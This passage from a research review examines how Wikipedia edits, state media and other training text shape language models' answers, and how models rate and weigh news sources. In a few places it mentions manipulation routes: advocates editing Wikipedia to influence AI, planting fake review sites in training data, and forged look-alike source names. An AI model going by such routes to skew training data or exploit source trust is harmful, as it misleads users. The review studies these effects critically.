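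The researchers next fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 236 passages, half of them from the edits and half picked at random from the rest of Wikipedia. They used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the whole training run to estimate how removing each passage would change the model's predictions. They repeated the run five times with the passages in different orders. Each time, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions all came from the edits. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten came from the edits, which is what chance would produce.

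Finally, they fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the control passages. They then measured each copy's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better:

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on control text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

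The researchers present the gap between 8.4 and 12.4 as confirmation that the edits have a causal effect. This is true in a narrow sense, because training on the edits did cause the improvement, but the last column shows that the control passages did the same for control text. Training on a subject almost always lowers a model's perplexity on that subject. The abstract also calls the animal-welfare text "held-out", but according to the methods section, both models were tested on the same two sets of text used to train them, so some of the improvement may be memorisation.

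The biggest weakness is that the controls came from unrelated articles, so neither fine-tuning experiment can separate the effect of these edits from the effect of any text about animal welfare. The paper acknowledges this and suggests using animal-welfare text by other writers in future work. Comparing the same articles before and after the edits would be even more useful, because it would measure the effect of the editor's changes.

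The researchers measured how well models predicted text. They did not measure what chatbots say, and they describe closing that gap as important future work. They have an interest in the result, because Alexa Gnauck, one of the three authors, belongs to the editing group, and the paper promotes Wikipedia editing as a cheap way for advocates to influence AI.

The paper nevertheless concludes that the edits have already shaped how the leading models handle animal welfare. It estimates that the edits are only two to five times more diluted in those models' training data than in its own experiments. The estimate treats the small model as if it had been trained on the edits among a trillion tokens of pretraining text, but they made up half of a set of 236 passages. It also assumes that developers upsample Wikipedia, which the Olmo 3 team did not do in pretraining.

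The paper also points out that newspapers, trade publications and press releases report the same welfare promises, and argues that these reports reinforce the edits. This argument works against the paper's conclusion, because if the reports are in the training data, a model could have learned about the promises even if nobody had edited Wikipedia.

Some narrower findings still hold. Fine-tuning on the edits made a small model better at predicting text about animal welfare, and the edits had much less influence on other questions about the same companies. Comparing the edits with each other is also informative, because it doesn't depend on the controls. The edits that ranked highly in most runs contained specific, dated facts, such as a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027, while brief statements of a politician's position rarely ranked that high. This could mean that models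 learn more from precise facts, or only that most of the questions were about company policies.

### An experiment that measured answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a better-controlled experiment on Chinese state media. They started with Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese text, and trained copies of it on three different sets of documents:

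- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date
- random Chinese web pages.

They then asked the models 144 questions about China, in Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, a model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that it is not and called China a democracy. After training on 64,000 matched articles, it also answered that China is not an autocracy, but described the system as a hybrid.

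The matched articles make this a much stronger test than the one with the animal-welfare edits. These articles covered similar events in the same language, so the subject alone can't explain why the scripted articles had more effect. The researchers also measured answers instead of perplexity. But they added the articles after pretraining, and they acknowledge that they can't know how closely this resembles how companies train commercial models.

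The same design would work for Wikipedia. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the supermarket articles from before the edits, a second on the edited versions and a third on animal-welfare text from elsewhere, then ask all three about the supermarkets. Nobody seems to have done this for advocates' edits or for deliberate tampering with training text, which security researchers study as a separate risk.

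### Romanian history in four languages

Researchers can also look for Wikipedia's influence by comparing its language editions with a model's answers in the same languages. If the Romanian and Hungarian editions describe a war differently, the model's answers about it in those languages might also differ.

Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. One statement was that Transylvania had a mostly Romanian population in 1918, and another was that the Treaty of Trianon, which gave Transylvania to Romania, was an injustice to Hungarians. For each statement, the researchers asked for a yes or no, then a score from 1 to 10, and then an essay, which another model scored for agreement with the statement.

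The format affected the answers. Models sometimes answered "yes" to a statement and then gave it a low score. They also answered identical questions inconsistently. When the researchers asked the same yes-or-no question four times, all four answers agreed in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian.

On some statements, the answers in one language differed from the rest. The researchers scored the answers in each language by their agreement with the consensus across all models and languages, where 1 is full agreement. Answers in Russian scored 0.15 on whether the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable". They scored 0.31 on whether the population, language and culture of Roman Dacia survived there after the Romans withdrew, which is central to Romanian claims about the nation's origins. Answers in Hungarian scored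 0.38 on the population of Transylvania. But answers in all four languages largely agreed that Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania.

The models often contradicted themselves within one language, so chance could explain small differences between languages, but it is less likely to explain a score of 0.15. Translation may explain some of that score, since "irrefutable" is a strong word and a Russian word with a slightly different meaning could change the answer. Cocu and colleagues attribute the differences to biases in each language's training data, but they didn't examine any training data.

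### Do the language editions explain the differences?

Wikipedia's editions disagree about Romanian history. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examined articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Hungary and Wallachia, a medieval state in what is now Romania. The Romanian, Hungarian and English articles contained 119 citations between them, but only two of the cited works appeared in more than one edition. A language model classified which side each citation supported, and human annotators mostly agreed with its classifications.

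| Edition | Citations supporting the Romanian account | Citations supporting the Hungarian account |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91% | 2% |
| Hungarian | 23% | 25% |
| English | 32% | 0% |

The Romanian edition is the outlier here, which fits one result from the study of models: they answered differently in Romanian than in the other languages on the statement that Wallachia and Moldavia were formed by breaking away from the Kingdom of Hungary. But this evidence covers only one statement and one battle, and nobody compared the models' answers with the text of the articles. A model could also have learned a Romanian account from sources other than Wikipedia, because Romanian editors mostly cite Romanian historians, whose views presumably also reach Romanian newspapers and school websites.

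Changes over time might help separate these explanations. Creanga and colleagues used a model to score articles from 0 to 100 for how far they favoured the Romanian side. The score for the Russian article on the Soviet takeover of Bessarabia in 1940 had fluctuated between 30 and 65, then rose to 72 in the January 2024 version. Researchers could check whether models trained on later data answer differently in Russian. But Creanga and colleagues suspect the article changed because some Russians became more critical of Soviet expansion after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If so, other Russian text probably changed at the same time.

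In some languages, web data contains far more text from state media than from Wikipedia. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages, and found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with state-scripted or state-selected news. These were only 1.64% of the documents, but about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. The comparison leaves out Wikipedia's mirrors, so the true ratio is probably lower. State media also spreads by copying, and only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

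The most direct test of whether Wikipedia explains these language effects concerns disputed inventions. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models who invented such things as the radio and the aeroplane. They covered 21 disputes in 12 languages and collected about 75,900 answers. The models usually acknowledged that people dispute the credit, and only 4.6% of answers gave a single name with no rival. But some inventors came up much more often when the question was in the language of the country that claims them:

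| Claimant | Language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

The researchers then checked whether the size of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question could explain this. Asking in the matching language multiplied the odds that a model would name the claimant by 1.59 before they adjusted for article size, and by 1.50 after. For a claimant that a model would otherwise name half the time, this is the difference between being named 61% and 60% of the time. Article size had no clear effect of its own.

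This is evidence against the simplest Wikipedia explanation, that a longer article makes a model more likely to mention someone. What the articles say could still matter. A Russian article on Popov could be as long as the English one but give him much more of the credit. A model might also learn the Russian version from the article on radio, whose size Guey and colleagues did not include. They suggest that the wider body of text in each language is responsible, but they couldn't measure it.

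An experiment with Persian supports the idea that text in a language affects a model's answers in that language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took Persian web pages, deleted every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts, and trained a small English model further on the rest. If the model could use its English knowledge in Persian, it should still have answered questions about these facts correctly, but in most cases it couldn't pick the right answer from a list of similar ones. The model had only 572 million parameters, so larger ones may transfer more. Still, the result suggests why a mistake in a small language edition of Wikipedia might persist in a model trained on the correct English version.

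No published study seems to have compared models' answers with a language edition under partisan control, such as the Croatian one described in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*. Such a study would have difficulty telling whether a model learned the edition's claims from Wikipedia or from sympathetic media, where they also circulated.

### What happens where Wikipedia's coverage is thin

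Wikipedia could also affect answers through what it leaves out. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and checked them against Wikipedia's article on the same subject. It marked each claim as supported, contradicted or, if the Wikipedia article did not settle the matter, unverifiable.

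In a random sample of articles written by GPT-5 mini, Wikipedia covered 57% of the subjects. On those subjects, it supported 68.4% of the model's claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 30.5%.

The researchers also had the models write about three historical topics, and claims about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia were the hardest to verify. On that topic, 35.1% of Llama 3.3 70B's claims and 24.8% of DeepSeek V3's were unverifiable, compared with 17.4% of DeepSeek's claims about the American civil rights movement. Wikipedia had articles on 70% of the subjects DeepSeek chose to write about for Dutch colonisation and 83% of those for civil rights. Less than 3% of the claims on any topic contradicted Wikipedia.

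The pattern was similar for obscure subjects. The models chose new subjects by following links in the articles they had already written. As GPT-5 mini moved further from its starting subject, the share of subjects that Wikipedia covered fell to 51%, and the share of unverifiable claims rose from 4% one link away to 43% six links away. The share of contradicted claims never exceeded 2%.

These results can't show that models know less about topics Wikipedia covers thinly, because the answers were checked against Wikipedia itself. If a model correctly names a minor colonial official whom Wikipedia's article never mentions, the claim counts as unverifiable. A short article also contradicts few claims, true or false, so a low contradiction rate is weaker evidence of accuracy on a thinly covered topic.

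A second check against 133 other reference, news, academic and government websites avoids part of this problem. By this measure, GPT-5 mini did no worse on subjects missing from Wikipedia. The sites supported 57.6% of its claims about those subjects, compared with 56.5% of its claims about a random sample of all subjects. But the comparison leaves out the subjects on which the researchers found no usable web evidence, which were more than a quarter of those missing from Wikipedia.

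Checking individual facts also reveals little about slant. When Saeed and Razniewski told the models to write from a left-leaning or a conservative point of view, the left-leaning articles on Dutch colonisation used more words such as "exploitation" and "plunder", while the conservative ones used more words about development. The accuracy of the claims hardly changed. A slanted Wikipedia article could therefore affect how a model tells a story without making any of its facts wrong.

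### Why a match does not identify the source

Wikipedia's influence on a model's answers is hard to isolate because a good article resembles the newspapers, books and reports it cites, and other websites, journalists and students borrow from the article. An answer that matches Wikipedia therefore usually matches much of the model's other training data too.

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, found that Wikipedia tends to mention right-of-centre public figures in somewhat more negative contexts than left-of-centre ones. Rozado also found a mild to moderate correlation between the positive and negative associations of political names in Wikipedia and those in OpenAI's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. Rozado thinks Wikipedia probably influenced the models, but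 concedes that something else could have influenced both. The report didn't test chatbot answers on this point.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated how far documents in several training corpora supported or opposed eight policies, such as restricting migration, and compared this with the answers of models trained on each corpus. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

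But the four pretraining corpora also had similar political stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model trained on one would match the others almost as well. Two of them were the Pile, which includes a Wikipedia snapshot, and RefinedWeb, which contains Wikipedia text only from other sites. Leaving out Wikipedia's own site evidently didn't make RefinedWeb's stance very different. Ceron and colleagues describe their findings as associations and don't claim that changing the data would change the models in proportion.

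Training a model only on Wikipedia would remove the influence of other sources. *LMEnt* did this with English Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and things appeared at each step of training, so researchers can trace a model's knowledge to specific articles. But they can't use such a model to measure how much Wikipedia matters when it is mixed with trillions of tokens from other sources.

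Removing Wikipedia from a large corpus would come closer to answering that. The Persian experiment is a useful guide because Oji and colleagues also trained a model on a corpus with a similar amount of text deleted at random, which let them separate the effect of losing the facts from the effect of having less data. They also found that deleting only sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer was not enough, because the remaining text still helped the model find the answer. An equivalent test for Wikipedia would have to remove mirrors and close paraphrases too. If the answers stayed the same, that would show only that other sources could replace Wikipedia, since the original model might still have learned its answers from Wikipedia.

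Mistakes that began on Wikipedia are better evidence of its influence on a model than accurate claims are, just as shared errors are good evidence of copying between websites. If a model repeats an invented date that an editor added in 2015 and that no earlier source contains, the date must have come from Wikipedia originally, but the model may have learned it from a mirror or from a newspaper that relied on the article.

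## How well models judge sources when asked

Tracing a model's answers back to a source is hard, but researchers can easily ask the model to assess the source. They have had models rate thousands of news sites and compared the ratings with people's. They have also tested which source a model favours when two sources offer the same text.

### How people rate news sites

Most of these studies rely on two organisations that rate the news. As *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes, NewsGuard scores sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether they publish false content, correct their errors and separate news from opinion. Sites scoring below 60 count as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale where higher numbers are worse, and sites scoring 7 or more are rated "low" or "very low".

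In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 sites. The rank correlation between pairs of sets, which is 1 if both put the sites in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. They consider this substantial agreement.

The raters agree less on individual outlets. On a scale from 0 to 1, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers. Still, because the raters broadly agreed on how outlets ranked, Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings and merged the sets into a single score for each outlet. They left out NewsGuard's ratings, which NewsGuard does not allow others to publish as part of such a score. On the merged scale, Reuters got 1.00, the *New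 York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and InfoWars 0.05.

Each score covers a whole website. Lin and colleagues concede that sites rarely publish work of uniform quality and that poor sites often reprint accurate reports from news agencies. Checking every item separately would take too much time and money.

The same problem is much worse for Wikipedia. A single score for the English edition would cover articles on subjects as different as helium and Gaza, and outside experts could not check millions of articles that anyone may change the next day. Wikipedia's editors grade articles, but those grades are not independent. To test whether a model rates a particular article correctly, a researcher would first need experts to check that article, as *Nature* did for its 42 pairs.

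### Ratings from a web address alone

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only a site's web address and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. The final version, from 2025, covers 7,523 sites and nine models from 2024: four from OpenAI (including GPT-4o), three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and two of Google's Gemini models.

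All nine models rated Reuters above 0.9. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings agreed with each other much more closely than with the experts'. The average rank correlation was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between a model and Lin's combined score. Every expert set except a simple list of unreliable sites had a correlation of at least 0.67 with that score, but this comparison is a little unfair to the models because Lin and colleagues built the score from most of those sets.

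Among models from the same company, larger ones more often declined to rate a site, especially an unpopular one, while smaller ones tended to rate it anyway and make mistakes. When the researchers checked 200 sites by hand, they found that five of the nine models had confused aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with the Animal Legal Defense Fund (aldf.org). In other cases, a model gave a numerical rating to a site it had failed to identify. A rating therefore doesn't prove that the model knows anything about the source, and declining to give one can be the better answer.

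To look for political bias, Yang and Menczer sorted 2,683 sites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter, and subtracted the expert rating of each site from the model's rating. By this measure, seven of the nine models were more generous to left-leaning sites than to right-leaning ones.

The bias was easy to change. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when the prompt said they identified as Republicans. When it called them Independents, five showed no significant bias, and the ratings were closer to the experts' than the default ratings were. A model can therefore rate the same source differently depending on whose opinion the prompt suggests.

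### Better at spotting bad outlets than good ones

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave models more information about each source by including the text of its homepage. They started with 7,715 English-language news sites. Many were dead or blocked the download, and the final comparison covers the 2,286 that all six models classified successfully. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these reliable and the rest unreliable. The models were Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B (both from Meta), GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.

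The models flagged 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 32% of them, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly flagged 35%.

These false alarms would matter more where unreliable sites are rarer than in the sample, about half of which was unreliable. If a search returned 900 reliable sites and 100 unreliable ones, a model with GPT-4o mini's false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 288 of the reliable sites. Even if it caught 97 of the unreliable ones, about three-quarters of the sites it flagged would be reliable.

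Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models also rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues suspect this happens because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training data, so a model misjudges legitimate conservative journalism that uses some of the same vocabulary. They don't take the pattern as a sign of partisan preference.

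The models also had to give keywords explaining each verdict. For reliable sites, these were mostly about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, and two models often gave "local news". For unreliable sites, they included "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and the words that models picked from the homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". But keywords summarising the homepages were similar for both groups, so reliable and unreliable sites seem to cover similar subjects.

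The keywords are weak evidence of the models' reasons, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its verdict. Comparing the models' performance with and without the homepage gives better evidence. Loru and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed sites and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Most of the information the models needed was evidently in their memory already, and the homepage hardly helped GPT-4o mini.

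In a smaller test, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 people follow the same procedure to judge Italian news sites. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and then looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles. The model and nearly all the people ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the model gave more weight to transparency about ownership, which professional raters also look for, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and good writing. On the 27 sites that both could assess, the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The model flagged every unreliable site but again flagged many reliable ones too.

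### Did the models see the answers?

Three other models did better on a much smaller test. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenAI's 2025 open model GPT-OSS 120B to rate the credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets. The rank correlation between the models' ratings and Media Bias/Fact Check's was 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones.

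These figures are far above the 0.50 in Yang and Menczer's study, but they aren't directly comparable, because the expert ratings were different and a few dozen outlets that appear in national opinion surveys are probably easier to rate accurately than thousands of sites. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Yang and Menczer found that larger models were not consistently more accurate, so newer models may not have improved.

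The models may also have scored highly because they remembered the answers. They had to explain each rating, and 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, another organisation whose ratings the study used, compared with 0.04% of Llama's and none of Mixtral's. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the models evaluated the outlets or recalled published ratings. A model could also recall a rating without naming its source, so recall could be more common than these percentages.

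The study offers another explanation for the models' political lean. On American outlets, the models' credibility ratings correlated weakly with Democrats' views (0.36 to 0.44) and either negatively or not at all with Republicans'. The experts' ratings were also much closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans', so a model that copied the experts would look left-leaning by this measure. This can't explain the bias that Yang and Menczer found, because they measured it relative to the experts' ratings.

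### Which source a model favours when the text is the same

Asking for a rating reveals only what a model answers when someone asks about a source. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, also measured preferences indirectly. They wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked the model to choose the story with the higher journalistic standards. Every outlet met every other outlet equally often, and the researchers controlled for the order of the stories. An outlet's preference score is

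P(s) = comparisons that s won / comparisons that included s.

A model that ignored the names would give every outlet about 50%. An outlet that won 30 of 40 comparisons would score 75%.

Khan and colleagues tested 12 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1 Mini, on news outlets, academic journals and online shops. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and their scores varied more between sources. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the sources in a similar order. The researchers suggest this may be due to the web data the models share.

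Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though. Two of the models came from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, one fine-tuned by Meta and the other by DeepSeek, and their preferences differed a lot.

Some preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision. This matters for Wikipedia, whose reliability depends heavily on the subject, because it means that a model can rate the same source differently on different subjects. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover a wide range of topics.

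Other preferences depended on how the prompt described the source. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its ordinary name but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck, apparently because it didn't connect the two. If a model makes the opposite mistake and confuses two different sources, a forger could exploit it by choosing a name that resembles a trusted one. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the founding year or the number of years since.

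Models' stated preferences about sources did not always match their choices. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X, but when it chose between stories, it favoured those from outlets with more. Auditors who only ask a model for ratings could therefore misjudge how it behaves.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning version. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which ones the models picked. Telling a model not to favour any source barely helped, and sometimes increased its preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

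In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They took pairs of search results that met the same requirements and swapped the sites they appeared to come from. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a product 27 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a site the model preferred than from one it avoided. For academic papers, the difference was 14 points.

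Using the source this way can be reasonable when a product's price is missing, because the shop's name is a clue to it. But when Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, Qwen3.5 27B still chose the preferred shop 94% of the time, down from 96%. Tulu 3 8B's rate fell from 88% to 59%.

A source label can also change a model's judgement even when it carries no information about accuracy. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political subjects, and varied only the supposed author. All four models agreed less when a text was attributed to "a person from China". Agreement fell most in DeepSeek's model, by 6 points overall and 24 on international politics.

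In one case, DeepSeek's model gave a text supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It wrote in its reasoning that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model had marked the text down for not fitting its author, rather than for being wrong.

### Track record or reputation

A model could have learned to rate Reuters highly because other documents in the corpus kept confirming Reuters's reports, or because many people have written that Reuters is reliable, and the rating would be the same either way.

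Yang and Menczer suspect that the models' judgements reflect each source's reputation. The models' explanations resemble published descriptions, such as GPT-4o's description of Reuters as "widely respected in the journalism community". If models from rival companies learned from the same descriptions, that would also explain why their judgements are so similar. The explanations that name rating organisations fit this account.

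Khan and colleagues looked for a simple sign of reputation in ten training corpora by counting how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. This rules out the simplest explanation, that models rank outlets by how often their names appear with that phrase. Reputation could still affect the rankings in other ways, since many of the passages about Fox News may be criticism that it falls short of those standards.

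Models can learn how far to trust a source from its track record alone. The experiments on implicit meta-learning used tags that had no reputation, and Song and colleagues did something similar with invented shops. They trained three models to pick the better of two products. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose its product over an equally good one 70% to 75% of the time. When it had the better product in 20% of the pairs, they chose its product 25% to 29% of the time. But this was fine-tuning that directly rewarded good choices, so it doesn't show that models form their opinions of real outlets the same way during pretraining.

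An experiment could separate the two by giving invented sources records and reputations that disagree:

| Invented source | Claims that other documents confirm | Published opinion of the source | Rating if the record decides | Rating if reputation decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Praise | High | High |
| B | 90% | Criticism | High | Low |
| C | 60% | Praise | Low | High |
| D | 60% | Criticism | Low | Low |

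Sources B and C are the informative ones. Each group would need many sources with random names, the same writing style and the same number of documents, and the praise and criticism could not mention specific claims. After training, the researchers would ask the model to rate each source and to answer questions that only B and C had covered and on which they disagreed. The model might rate C above B but still give B's version of the facts, which would mean that its ratings came from the sources' reputations even though its beliefs came from their track records.

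A source's reputation may be at least as good a guide as its agreement with other documents. NewsGuard's staff can check whether a site corrects its errors, whereas a model that learns from agreement may be counting copies. But reputation doesn't help with sources that nobody has written about, including most mirrors of Wikipedia, and it can be manipulated. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could set up fake review sites to plant good ratings in training data.

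Wikipedia would be a good test of the difference in existing models, because people have written a great deal about its overall reliability and much less about individual articles. Grokipedia would be an even better test, because journalists were reviewing it within weeks of its launch, and a model could learn their verdict while training on few or none of its articles. The studies above cover news outlets, journals, shops and hotels, so their results don't transfer directly to an encyclopedia.

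Well-known failures would make poor test questions, because a model that gives a low rating to the old Croatian edition or the old article on the Warsaw concentration camp may have been trained on the reports that exposed them. A better test would use obscure articles whose errors nobody has yet pointed out. Experts would check a sample of articles to find the faulty ones, researchers would match each with an accurate article of similar length and style, and the model would rate both from their titles alone. If it consistently rated the faulty articles lower, published criticism would be an unlikely explanation.

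## Whether models act on what they know about sources

A model could rate a faulty Wikipedia article as unreliable and still repeat its errors after reading it. This matters most when an assistant searches the web, because the pages it finds may contradict each other or what the model learned in training. Several research teams have created such knowledge conflicts to test whether the source of a claim affects which version a model accepts.

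### A wrong number credited to a news site

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called Learn2Discern from 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Some are ordinary trivia. Many others come from American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. Each trial works like this:

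1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Multiply the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.
3. Tell the model that a particular news site gave the resulting number, and ask what it thinks now.
4. Record the second answer.

The researchers used 132 real news sites and the combined reliability scores that Lin and colleagues had calculated. They picked 22 sites for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability. Their main measure is

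source discernment = ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, R),

where P₁ and P₂ are the model's first and second answers, R is the site's reliability score, and ρ is the rank correlation over all trials. A positive value means that the model tends to change its answer more for reliable sites. Zero means that reliability makes no difference.

In an invented trial, the true answer is 40 pupils per teacher and the model first answers 50. The researchers double the true answer to 80 and credit it to a site with a reliability score of 0.9. The model now answers 60, a change of 10. In another trial, also invented, they credit the same 80 to a site with a score of 0.3, and the model changes its answer from 50 to 70. This change is twice as large even though the site is less reliable, which lowers the model's source discernment.

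A second measure, truth discernment, replaces R with the amount by which the claim would improve the model's answer. Here that amount is |50 − 40| − |80 − 40| = −30, which means the claim would make the answer worse, so the model should hardly have changed its answer for either site.

Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between models' updating and a site's reliability was 0.03. The correlation with the site's popularity was 0.07, about twice as large but still tiny. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

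The formula makes models look somewhat worse than they are. It measures each change in the question's own units, so a revised population figure may move by millions and a revised class size by ten. Because these differences have nothing to do with the source, even a perfectly discerning model would score well below 1. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) avoids this problem with a measure adapted from research on how people take advice. It places the model's estimate on a scale where 0 matches the other sources and 1 matches the source in question. In the invented trial, with the model's first answer as the zero point, the better site scores (60 − 50)/(80 − 50), or one-third, and the worse one scores two-thirds.

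Another result shows that units don't explain the failure. In comparisons limited to trials with the same question and multiplier, models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ties count as half, so a model that always kept its first answer would also score 50%. But the models often changed their answers. They moved a wrong answer towards the truth in 21.3% of all trials, moved a wrong answer further from it in 22.1%, and moved away from a correct answer in 8.2%.

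### Newer models judge claims better, but not sources

These are the results for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |

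Newer models had better truth discernment than older ones in all four pairs compared, and larger models had better truth discernment than smaller ones in three of four. Source discernment had no such trend. It rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, then lost most of that gain with GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, while judging a news site requires knowledge of that site. None of the 13 models was released after GPT-5, so these results can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

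A model can get a negative value in the table without preferring falsehoods. If it always moved its answer halfway towards whatever number it was given, it would make its largest changes for the most extreme claims, which are usually wrong.

Models also made the best use of outside claims on subjects where their first answers were accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the accuracy of first answers and the quality of updates was 0.58. This is a problem for web search, which is supposed to help most on subjects a model knows little about.

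Misleading context can make a model answer a question wrongly even if it had consistently answered it correctly before. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8%. Its answers held up better when it could also answer questions about related facts. Under pressure from simulated peers, its accuracy dropped by 17.6% on the questions where it did best on related facts, and by 28.8% on those where it did worst. If the same applies to Wikipedia, an incorrect page should mislead models most on obscure subjects.

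### Misjudging a source and failing to apply the judgement

A model could fail to favour reliable sites because it doesn't know which ones are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues ran trials in which the model had to rate the site from 0 to 1 before giving its second answer. The prompt also told it to change its answer more when the site was more reliable.

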